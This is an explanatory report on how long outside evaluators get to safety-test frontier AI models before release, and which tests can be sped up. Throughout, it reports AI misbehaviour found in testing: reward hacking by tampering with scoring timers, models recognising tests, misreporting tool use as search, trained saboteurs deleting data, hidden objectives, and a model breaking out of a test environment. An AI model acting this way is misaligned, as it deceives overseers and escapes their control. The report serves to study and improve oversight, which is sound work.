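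Withdrawing a model works least well against the catastrophic harms in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI tracks a danger there only if its harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy, so by that criterion it can't rely on withdrawal. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) adds that withdrawal stops people misusing a model through the public service but leaves the weights with the developer, where somebody could steal them.

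### Harm before release

In that post, METR mainly argues that a launch is the wrong moment to focus on. Testing before release makes sense for cars and toys because the main danger is to customers. But a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves might steal it, employees might misuse it, or the model might pursue unintended goals. METR compares this to research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories must take precautions long before there is any product.

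METR therefore recommends testing models earlier, at the latest before a company uses them widely internally. It also wants better forecasts of what models will be able to do, stronger security, closer monitoring, more disclosure and protection for whistleblowers. It still calls testing before release "likely a necessary measure", though insufficient by itself, and says developers should not stop doing it.

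The case grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote afterwards that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. He argued that a clever model with bad goals would already cause harm during training or internal tests. If the test environment is insecure, longer testing could even add to the danger by giving the model more time to escape.

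METR has since put part of this approach into practice. In a podcast recorded in May 2026, Robert Wiblin said a red-teamer had spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining himself as an evil version of its model Claude and working out how to launch a rogue AI there without getting caught. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists two wider risk assessments in 2026, from February to March and from August to October. METR also continued to evaluate individual models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Even the early exercises take weeks, so testing at an earlier stage still requires time.

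Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that developers give outsiders access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". He thinks short testing windows and limited access result from that dependence. Testers often share one connection to the model with capped usage, and extra days would only partly make up for this. Chan also warned that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. More time with such a model may only produce more examples of good behaviour.

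These are strong reasons not to treat a long testing window as proof of safety, but they apply much less to regressions. If a new version of ChatGPT gives worse advice than the old one, most of the harm comes after its release, so a test shortly before launch is well timed to prevent it. Such tests could be both insufficient against theft or sabotage, as METR claims, and rushed by developers, as the critics claim.

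### Causes that extra days leave in place

Testing does not make a model worse, so regressions begin in training. Shorter testing is to blame for a regression only if more time would have stopped it from reaching users. Sceptics can point to three cases in which more time might not have done so.

The first possible alternative cause is a missing test. In April 2025 OpenAI decided to stop assessing before release whether its models could persuade or manipulate people, and to rely on usage rules and monitoring instead. One outside safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable, partly because persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release. But extra days for the remaining tests would be unlikely to reveal a change in how persuasive or manipulative a model was, because those tests did not measure it.

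Managers may also overrule a warning, as OpenAI did when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update even though some testers felt uneasy about it. More testing time might not have changed that decision unless it had produced more convincing evidence.

Training can also improve one behaviour at the expense of another. A model trained to refuse fewer harmless requests may also refuse fewer harmful ones. More testing can measure this trade-off but can't remove it. The developer has to retrain the model and then test the new checkpoint.

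Time matters a great deal for repairing faults and checking the repairs. Suppose that a full round of tests takes two days and a repair takes three. In twelve days, a developer can test the model, repair it, test it again, and then repair and test it once more. A developer with only four days can find the fault but doesn't have time to repair it and check the result. Automation helps most with this problem. If the tests took an hour, four days would be enough for one repair and a second round of tests, provided that the automated tests could detect the fault.

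## Have testing windows become shorter?

Testing windows are much shorter now than they were for GPT-4 in 2023. But since 2024 they have lengthened for some models and shortened for others, and there are too few published figures to show a steady decline. Most of these figures come from system cards and testers' reports, which sometimes give the dates an outside group received a model or finished its work.

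miclchen collected such dates in a list in 2026. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research. miclchen spot-checked and corrected the results, and advises readers to check the original sources. Some of the entries have direct confirmation. OpenAI (2025) gives the length of METR's work on o3 and o4-mini in the system card for those models, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) dates the outside red teaming of GPT-4o, and METR has published a day-by-day account of its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Where the last column of the table names miclchen, the figure depends on the list's quotations.

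The access period runs from the day testers received their first checkpoint to the launch, and days are calendar days unless marked otherwise in the table. UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI is its American counterpart, and SecureBio tests models for biological risks.

| Model and launch | Evaluator | Days of access | Days of work | Version tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | No figure; recruiting began about 7 months before launch | No figure | No details | miclchen |
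| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | No figure | February 2024 checkpoint | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Over 100 red teamers | About 70 | No figure | Various snapshots | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | No figure | 7 | A late version | *Washington Post* |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 15 | 12 | No details | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 9 | 6 | No details | miclchen |
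| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | No figure | Mostly within 7 | No details | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 | No figure | Earlier checkpoint | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | No figure | 15 | Earlier checkpoints | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Outside evaluators | 7 | No figure | No details | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 28 | About 21 | No details | miclchen |
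| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 | Under 7 | Early snapshot | miclchen; Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 15 | 10 to first draft | Early and final checkpoints | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | At least 11 | 8 | No details | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One-week window | At least 2–3 of red teaming | No details | miclchen |
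| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | No figure | 3 working days | No details | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One-week window | No figure | No details | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 | Fewer than 12 | Two checkpoints | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 21 | 8 | Two pre-release checkpoints | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | No figure | No figure | Final checkpoint | METR |

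### Ten weeks and one week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o has both one of the longest testing windows in the table and one of the shortest, because the two windows cover different work by different people. Outside red teamers worked on it from early March to late June 2024, including about ten weeks before the launch on 13 May. OpenAI's preparedness team did its catastrophic-risk evaluations in one week.

The ten-week and one-week figures also cover tests of different abilities. The red teamers concentrated on new risks from spoken input and output, and every version they received could process audio. Most of the preparedness evaluations dealt with text and images. OpenAI did not release the new voice feature in May, so part of the ten weeks went into testing something users did not yet have. Red teaming then continued for about six weeks after the text and image features launched. Ten weeks therefore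 overstates the testing window for the model released in May, while one week leaves out the red teaming.

OpenAI also increased the number of testers, from 10 red teamers on early checkpoints to 30 in a second phase and 65 in each of the last two. It did not publish the dates of these phases. If the early phases took up most of March and April, a fairly small group did much of the testing before the launch.

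### The fall after GPT-4

The claim that testing time fell sharply depends on GPT-4's testing window, which is among the least precisely documented in the table. The *Financial Times* reported that it lasted six months. OpenAI said that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, but did not say how long any of them had access to the model. Some may have joined late or worked on it only occasionally.

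Even a cautious reading suggests that testing windows have become much shorter. A GPT-4 tester told the *Financial Times* about discoveries made two months into the work, so at least some testers must have had more than two months. Apart from GPT-4o's red teamers, no outside group in the table has a documented window of more than 28 days for any later model. The window for o1-preview, eighteen months after GPT-4, was six days.

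Testing windows have shortened partly because developers now release models more often. METR tested four OpenAI releases in 2025 and spent roughly eight weeks on them in total, counting its one-week access to GPT-4.5 as a week of work. Giving each of those models six months would have meant testing several at once or releasing fewer.

Testers can also reuse what they learned from earlier models. METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by asking whether it was a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, which METR had studied three months earlier, rather than starting from scratch. This is a reasonable way to estimate whether a model has become dangerously capable, because abilities have tended to grow fairly predictably. It is less helpful for finding regressions, since each new release can introduce one.

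### Since 2024, some windows have grown and others have shrunk

The fairest way to look for a trend is to follow the same evaluator and developer over time. METR's work with OpenAI provides the longest series, in which testing time more than tripled in a year and then fell by about half. METR had o1-preview for 6 days in September 2024, GPT-4.5 for 7 days in February 2025, and o3 for 15 days that spring. It spent about three weeks on GPT-5 that summer, but finished its first draft report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten days after first getting access to the model in November.

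Sources differ on how long testers had with o3. OpenAI wrote that METR's work "spanned 15 days", while METR, according to miclchen, wrote of "only three weeks". The two figures would agree if OpenAI was counting working days, but OpenAI did not say so. Some other testers told the *Financial Times* that they had less than a week. That doesn't contradict METR's figure, because a developer can give different groups access at different times.

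METR's evaluation of GPT-5 improved on earlier ones in more than length. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that "increased access" and better methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with earlier models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes these changes. METR used software to review the model's written reasoning, which exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about matters that METR could not test. A three-week evaluation without this information would have been less informative, so the extra time does not fully explain the improvement.

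Testers may be able to use only a small part of their testing window, as METR's account of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second was final. On 12 November, it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published its findings on 19 November. All the results in the published report date from after the bug warning, except those METR clearly attributes to an early checkpoint. METR describes the evaluation as taking two weeks, but it gathered its main results in seven days at most, only two of them before the preliminary report was due. The earlier days still helped, because METR could prepare its tests and study the early checkpoint's failures.

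Testing of Anthropic's models gives two shorter series, one from UK AISI and one from CAISI. UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch in September 2025, and Charnock and colleagues report that the institute and Apollo had less than a week to evaluate it. Anthropic described this as "fairly short notice". UK AISI then had 8 days, or about six working days, for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, but only three working days for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. CAISI had one week for each Opus model. Because UK AISI's time fell by about half between the two Opus launches while CAISI's stayed the same, it is hard to blame a single policy at Anthropic. UK AISI may have started late or been busy with another model.

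An evaluation can be short for reasons other than the launch date. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) appeared on 23 April. SecureBio might have continued testing during the two weeks in between if it had wanted to and OpenAI had allowed it. OpenAI also collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before the release. Their use of the model was also a form of testing, and perhaps a better way to notice a decline in everyday tasks, but OpenAI's summary does not give its duration.

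There is less evidence for later models. METR does not say in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol how long it had the final checkpoint. Its list of model evaluations includes one of Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, but gives no durations. The list contains six evaluations done in partnership with developers in 2025 and two in 2026. By then METR was also doing wider risk assessments inside AI companies, so having fewer reports on individual models does not necessarily mean it was doing less work.

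### The standard of 20 business days

Appendix 3.4 of the European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, suggests a minimum of 20 days for evaluations, covering most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, applies the figure more narrowly, saying that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems", according to miclchen.

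Of the windows in the table with exact dates that fall after the code's publication, only GPT-5's reaches the standard of 20 business days. There were exactly 20 weekdays from METR's first access on 10 July to the launch on 7 August, or 17 if the count stops on 1 August, when METR shared its preliminary results. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, there were 11 weekdays between METR's first access and the day METR published its findings. UK AISI had three days with Opus 4.6.

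These shortfalls do not prove that a developer broke the code, because the developer's own staff may have tested the model for much longer and the code's wording leaves room for exceptions. A minor update also needs less scrutiny than a new kind of model. METR considered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a small step from GPT-5, so a developer could argue that the AEF-1 figure did not apply to it. That argument is harder to make for every release in a row, because small steps can add up to a large one.

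Charnock and colleagues argue that short access often reveals only obvious weaknesses. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually do little more than try basic prompts, attempt some red teaming and run public benchmarks. They need more time to adapt their methods, design new ones, repeat failed tests and build software that brings out a model's abilities. With more time, they can also repeat each test often enough to separate a real result from chance. Charnock and colleagues add that this protects developers as well, since hurried testers may overestimate a danger as easily as they miss one.

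METR's experience partly supports this and partly contradicts it. METR repeated its tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in a week or less after the warning about the bug. In its 15 days with o3 and o4-mini, it also found behaviour that was not obvious. In about 1 per cent of all task attempts, o3 engaged in reward hacking, meaning it raised its score by cheating instead of doing the task. In one task, where the model had to make a piece of software run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by altering the timer.

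METR could do this because it already had the tasks, the software and people who knew how to read the results. A group with a mature set of tests can learn a lot in two weeks, but it may learn nothing if the model behaves in a way those tests cannot handle.

### The assessment that Apollo did not make

Apollo Research had a short window to test Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The group received a first checkpoint on Saturday, 24 January 2026, and a second on the following Monday. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February, eight working days after the second checkpoint arrived. Apollo has indicated that its actual testing time was shorter than these dates suggest.

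According to the passage of Anthropic's system card that miclchen quotes, Apollo decided not to provide a formal assessment "at this stage" because it expected that developing suitable experiments "would have taken a significant amount of time". Anthropic released the model without one.

One likely difficulty is that a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo had raised this concern a few months earlier about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. Solving this may require more realistic tests or access to the model's internal workings, and neither is easy to arrange in a week.

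Of the cases in the table, this one most clearly links a short testing window to a lost result. Apollo had the model and knew what it wanted to find out, but lacked a suitable test and the time to build one. The case also makes it harder to separate a missing test from a lack of time, because Apollo might have built the test if the window had been longer.

But this case is limited evidence, because Apollo did not say how long the experiments would have taken, and even 20 business days might not have been enough. Nobody knows whether the assessment would have found anything wrong. Apollo's refusal was also more useful to readers than a hasty approval, because it showed them that the assessment was missing, whereas another group might have published a reassuring but weak result.

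Outside scrutiny of Opus 4.6 continued after its launch. METR's *Featured Research* lists a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for the model dated 12 March, five weeks after users received the model. A late review can still inform decisions about Anthropic's internal use of the model and the next release, but it cannot prevent harm in those five weeks.

### "Days instead of weeks" in 2026

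In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, "in some cases just days instead of weeks". This is the most recent testimony about a general decline, and it is consistent with UK AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 and, less closely, SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5. However, Axios did not name the testers or the models, or say which earlier testing windows the testers had in mind. METR's three weeks on GPT-5 would be an unusually high starting point for the comparison, and METR's windows in late 2024 were already measured in days.

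Axios also reported that testing was becoming harder to fit into the time available, because bigger tests use more computing power and testers quickly reach their usage caps. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, it allowed the model up to 32 million tokens (small pieces of text) per attempt at a task, its largest allowance until then. It examined 385 attempts across two sets of tasks. If all of them had used the full allowance, the model would have processed more than 12 billion tokens. The real total was probably lower, since few attempts gained much after the first 5 million tokens, but a usage cap could easily stretch such an evaluation beyond a short window.

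Suppose four groups share a connection equally for eight days, and each could have used the connection's full capacity. Each group gets as much use of the model as it would have had alone in two days. The developer can accurately report eight days of access even if every group complains, also accurately, that it had time for only a quarter of its tests.

Money can limit safety testing as much as time does. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find serious, unpublished flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

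Checking results also takes more work now. METR's software flagged 27 attempts by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as possible cheating, and staff who read them judged that 14 were actual cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any public model METR had tested with the same software, which meant more attempts to find and judge. So even if windows had stayed the same length since 2024, testers could do less in them. This may be part of what Axios's sources experienced, although they complained specifically about the number of days.

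### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring outside evaluators into their companies with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could follow a model during training instead of waiting for a checkpoint shortly before release. This could help a group in Apollo's position more than an extra week of access, because the group could find out that its tests did not work and start building better ones months before the launch.

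Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a broader argument for the change. It says that until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. Like METR, Apollo objects that such tests come too late to prevent harm inside the company, and it adds that they reveal little about the company's monitoring or its response to warning signs. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face break-in supports its point about timing, since it happened long before any final test could have caught it.

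Both companies have begun to carry out their promises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. OpenAI's agreements with four groups followed on 16 November. thezvi objected to the terms but welcomed the choice of groups and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to make the agreements.

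It is too early to tell whether these pledges have lengthened testing before launches. OpenAI's first assessments are not tied to a particular launch, and Anthropic's arrangement with METR was only weeks old when OpenAI made its agreements. The pledges may also make testing windows harder to measure. An evaluator who has worked inside a company since the spring could claim six months of access to a model launched in the autumn, yet have had only two days with the final version, the period that would matter most for finding regressions.

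Apollo Research warned that the pledges could turn out to be nearly empty. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the dangers as inadequate access, too few resources, and findings that have little influence on the company's decisions. Developers still have a large say in all three and considerable control over what outsiders can see and publish, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

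*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) reports that developers usually grant access to private information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens and what it covers, and can also influence whether its results are published. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic deep assessments with reviews after each major change and constant automated monitoring, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Under their proposal, a new release would trigger another review even if auditors had examined the company a month earlier.

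### What the published figures leave out

The largest gap in this evidence is how long developers spend on their own testing, which they rarely publish. They do most of the testing before a release, and only they can compare every checkpoint with the previous model. The table has only one entry for a developer's own team, the one week that the *Washington Post* reported for GPT-4o, citing an anonymous source. If outside groups lost half their time, the table would look the same whether developers had doubled their internal testing or cut it.

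The outside evaluations with published dates may not be typical either. As miclchen points out, many models had outside testers but nobody disclosed how long they had. These missing cases could bias the record in either direction, since developers have a reason to publish long windows, which look responsible, and testers have a reason to mention short ones, which explain the limits of their findings. Apollo wrote that outside testers often had the final checkpoint, whereas most of the versions identified in the table were earlier ones, which suggests that the sample is unusual in at least this respect.

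The figures also rarely show how long testers had the final version. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the exception. METR had the eventual final checkpoint for the 12 days before it published its report, and knew for 8 of those days that it was final. Without similar dates for other models, outsiders cannot tell whether the last and most important part of the testing window has become shorter.

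## Which safety tests can be done faster?

OpenAI's claim that automation saves time is true of only some safety tests. Software can put thousands of questions to a model at once, but it can't make cells grow faster or tell a researcher which risks to look for. A test can't finish before its slowest step does, and that step differs between kinds of test.

| Kind of test | What sets its duration | What a shorter test may miss |
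|---|---|---|
| Stored questions with automated grading | Computing power and usage caps | Small changes in rare failures |
| Automated search for unexpected behaviour | Writing scenarios, then reading suspicious transcripts | Failures that averages and summaries hide |
| Replay of earlier users' conversations | Computing power, once the system exists | Failures too rare to appear in the sample |
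| Red teaming by people | The number of experts, and the time each needs to follow up a suspicion | Attacks that take several attempts to work out |
| Fine-tuning for elicitation | Collecting data, training and testing, in that order | What a determined user could get the model to do |
| Long agent tasks | The length of one attempt, and checks for cheating | The hardest tasks, which reveal most about new models |
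| Long user conversations | The number of exchanges, or months of use with real people | Behaviour that changes as a conversation develops |
| Laboratory trials | Biology, recruitment and working hours | What people can achieve in practice |

### Measuring a known failure

Automation saves the most time when testers already know what failure they are looking for. Suppose a chatbot invents a court case in 0.1 per cent of its answers about the law, and its developer wants to know whether a new version does so in 0.2 per cent. The number of answers the developer needs from each model is approximately

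*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is about 23,500 answers per model.

If producing and grading each answer takes one minute, and 500 run in parallel, the test takes about 47 minutes. If a person spends five minutes reading each answer, the test takes about 1,960 hours, or nearly a year of full-time work.

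The time saved depends on how common the failure is. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10 to 20 per cent takes about 200 answers according to the formula, and two people could read those in a day. Detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.11 per cent takes about 1.6 million answers, and even the software would need 55 hours to process them.

Automated graders also make mistakes. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, 23,500 answers contain about 24 real failures. A grader that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good answers would add about 235 false alarms, enough to obscure a doubling of the real failures. A person could check the flagged answers in about 22 hours, far less than the 1,960 hours needed to check every answer, but this would still take up most of a three-day testing window.

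OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes an automated test result that people had to check. The tests suggested that it was harder to infer what the model was doing from its written reasoning than it had been with GPT-5, with large declines in two groups of tests. Staff read samples and concluded that faults in the grading might explain much of the decline. They could not rule out a real decline in one of the groups, and OpenAI said it would leave both out of future system cards until it had fixed the tests. OpenAI published the card on 5 March 2026 and updated this part seven weeks later.

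All of these savings apply only to failures for which someone has written a test.

### Searching for unexpected failures

Developers now use AI agents to question a new model and look for anything suspicious, including failures that nobody has listed. Researchers can test these agents by training a model to misbehave in a particular way and seeing whether the agents discover it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how Anthropic first ran this test with human investigators instead of agents.

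In July 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported on three such agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. One agent investigated a model that the researchers had trained to conceal a goal. The agent succeeded in only 13 per cent of attempts and tended to fix on an early theory. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Extra computing power can therefore replace some of the time an investigation takes, but the combined agents still failed in most attempts.

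The second agent wrote tests for behaviours that the researchers named. In 88 per cent of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and most failures involved subtle or rare behaviours. The third agent received no description of what to look for and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it did so by producing many possibly worrying transcripts that a person then had to review. The 88 per cent figure is therefore for a much easier task than finding an unexpected regression.

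Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a public version of this kind of tool. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences, an AI agent acts it out with the model under test, and another AI model scores the transcript. Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 scenarios and said that researchers could use it to test an idea in minutes. But it found that current AI models were not very good at inventing scenarios from scratch, and that Petri worked best with specific instructions from people. Petri therefore mainly speeds up tests for problems that someone already suspects.

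The best evidence on how much human time such a search needs is a blind trial in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 scenarios, using the same settings as a real pre-release audit. Bowman, who does a similar job in such audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

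Bowman classified all five correctly. Reading 2,100 transcripts at five minutes each would have taken 175 hours, so the software saved a lot of time. But its summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had correctly flagged individual transcripts from the other two, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of results. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A developer that skipped those two hours of reading would have missed two of the three saboteurs.

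The trial also produced some false leads. One harmless model gave a clearly misleading report while acting as a monitor, and Bowman assigned each harmless model some probability, below 50 per cent, of being a saboteur. In a real audit, staff would have spent more time following up these leads. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so a more secretive model might well have escaped detection.

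All five models misbehaved more than the version of Claude that Anthropic had released. If the researchers had compared the saboteurs with that version, the average scores alone would have exposed them. Automated comparison works better when the predecessor behaves well, because a decline is then easier to see.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. An agent that could only chat with the models identified about 37 per cent of the behaviours, and the best extra tools raised this to just over 50 per cent. The agent could submit up to ten guesses about each model, and one correct guess counted as a success. In a real audit, people would also have to check the wrong guesses.

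The agent easily found flattery, which appeared in almost every reply. It was much worse at finding behaviours that depended on context, such as praising only people who said they worked at Anthropic. It also followed false leads and often stopped using a helpful tool after five to ten tries. A longer run with the same habits might not have helped much, but better instructions might have.

### Replaying conversations with the old model

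OpenAI has developed a faster test that is particularly well suited to finding regressions. It uses real conversations with the current model, so testers don't have to write the questions. It removes identifying details and the model's last reply, then has the new model write a reply instead. Software grades the new replies and estimates how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur after release.

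OpenAI first tried this in the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking, using conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking. It estimated, for example, that about 47 in every 100,000 of the new model's replies would violate its harassment policy before other safeguards act. OpenAI described the exercise as primarily a check for worrying regressions, and would have investigated further if it had found a large decline in an important category.

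In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested how accurate such forecasts are. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases and compared their forecasts with what happened after launch. For GPT-5.4, they tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and finalised their forecasts before looking at the results. However, the forecasts included a software update made after launch, so they were not exactly the ones OpenAI had when it decided to release the model.

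The researchers also compared replay with OpenAI's usual stored test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models. Among behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. The stored prompts did so in 7 of 13, about what chance would give. Thirteen cases are not many, but the result counts against OpenAI's defence of fast testing, because the company was using the stored prompts in its launch decisions and they revealed little about whether a model was getting worse.

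For GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. On the behaviours that changed most, it was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases, but a developer doesn't know in advance which behaviours those will be. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

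The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the replay software and the real service, and have since fixed the difference they suspect most.

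Calculator hacking is also the method's main success. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated search found it when they later replayed that release. OpenAI could therefore have known about it before launch if the system had existed then. But the behaviour was fairly common, and it was the only new one the researchers knew of in the conversations they studied.

More computing power lets testers replay more conversations, but OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Testers also have no conversations to replay for a feature that doesn't exist yet, so the method can't show how people will use it.

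Outside evaluators can't easily copy this approach because they rarely have access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried substituting 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. With these, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9 per cent of the time. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data.

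### Laboratory trials

Experiments with people are much harder to speed up. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could also be useful for making a biological weapon. The study gave 153 people with little experience five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and the latest AI models, and the rest could use only the internet.

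The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants had to work out their own methods and could repeat failed attempts. One task required them to keep human cells alive and growing through three transfers to fresh containers. A bigger laboratory could have taken more people, but the cells would still have needed the same time to grow.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, and the AI group finished that task about six days sooner on average. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have hindered the participants slightly or helped them a great deal.

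Even eight weeks was too short for a clear answer, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Stopping after four weeks would probably have left even fewer successes to compare. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need to run longer.

A trial this long can't fit between the final checkpoint and launch of most models. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 both came out during this one. The researchers gave participants access to both models before the trial ended, but didn't publish their results until February 2026.

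Slow trials can still make fast tests more useful by showing how far to trust them. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI models gave beginners much less help in the laboratory than the models' very high scores on written biology tests might suggest. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show physical technique. A developer that relied on the written tests would have been too cautious, which is the safer mistake. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

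### Fine-tuning, long tasks and long conversations

Fine-tuning for elicitation is slow because its steps must happen in order, and testers often have to start again with better data. They can prepare the data before a checkpoint arrives, but they have to repeat the training on each new version. Outside testers often can't fine-tune a model at all because they can only send it questions and read its answers. Charnock and colleagues include custom fine-tuning in the deepest of their three levels of access.

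A reassuring score is hard to interpret without enough elicitation. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could choose the best moments for rare acts of sabotage, but according to thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company doubted the result because it had little confidence that it had drawn out the model's full ability.

Long agent tasks have a similar problem. Testers can run many attempts at once, but within an attempt each step depends on the one before. If a model works on a task for ten hours, the test takes at least ten hours however many computers the testers have. A software fault may add another ten.

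OpenAI has found a partial shortcut by extending replay to coding agents. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff and had a newer model redo the last part of each. Another AI model imitated the tools, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could have caused the damage they wanted to predict. When a third model had to pick out the real session, it at first picked the imitation only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to guessing, once the imitating model could consult records including the original session and code. The method lets testers start a new model in the middle of a long job, but it doesn't show what the model would have done earlier in the job.

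Software can also speed up tests of long conversations by simulating the user. Before it released GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced tests in which simulated users discuss subjects such as self-harm and emotional dependence over many exchanges. The simulated user reacts to the model's replies, and software grades every reply instead of only the last one. If each exchange takes half a minute, a conversation with 200 exchanges takes 100 minutes, and thousands of conversations can run at once.

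How much time simulated users save depends on how closely they resemble real ones. A person may return to a chatbot every night for months and come to rely on it in ways that an afternoon's simulation doesn't reproduce. Only a study of real users could show whether this happens, and it would take about as long as the habit takes to form.

### When the model cheats

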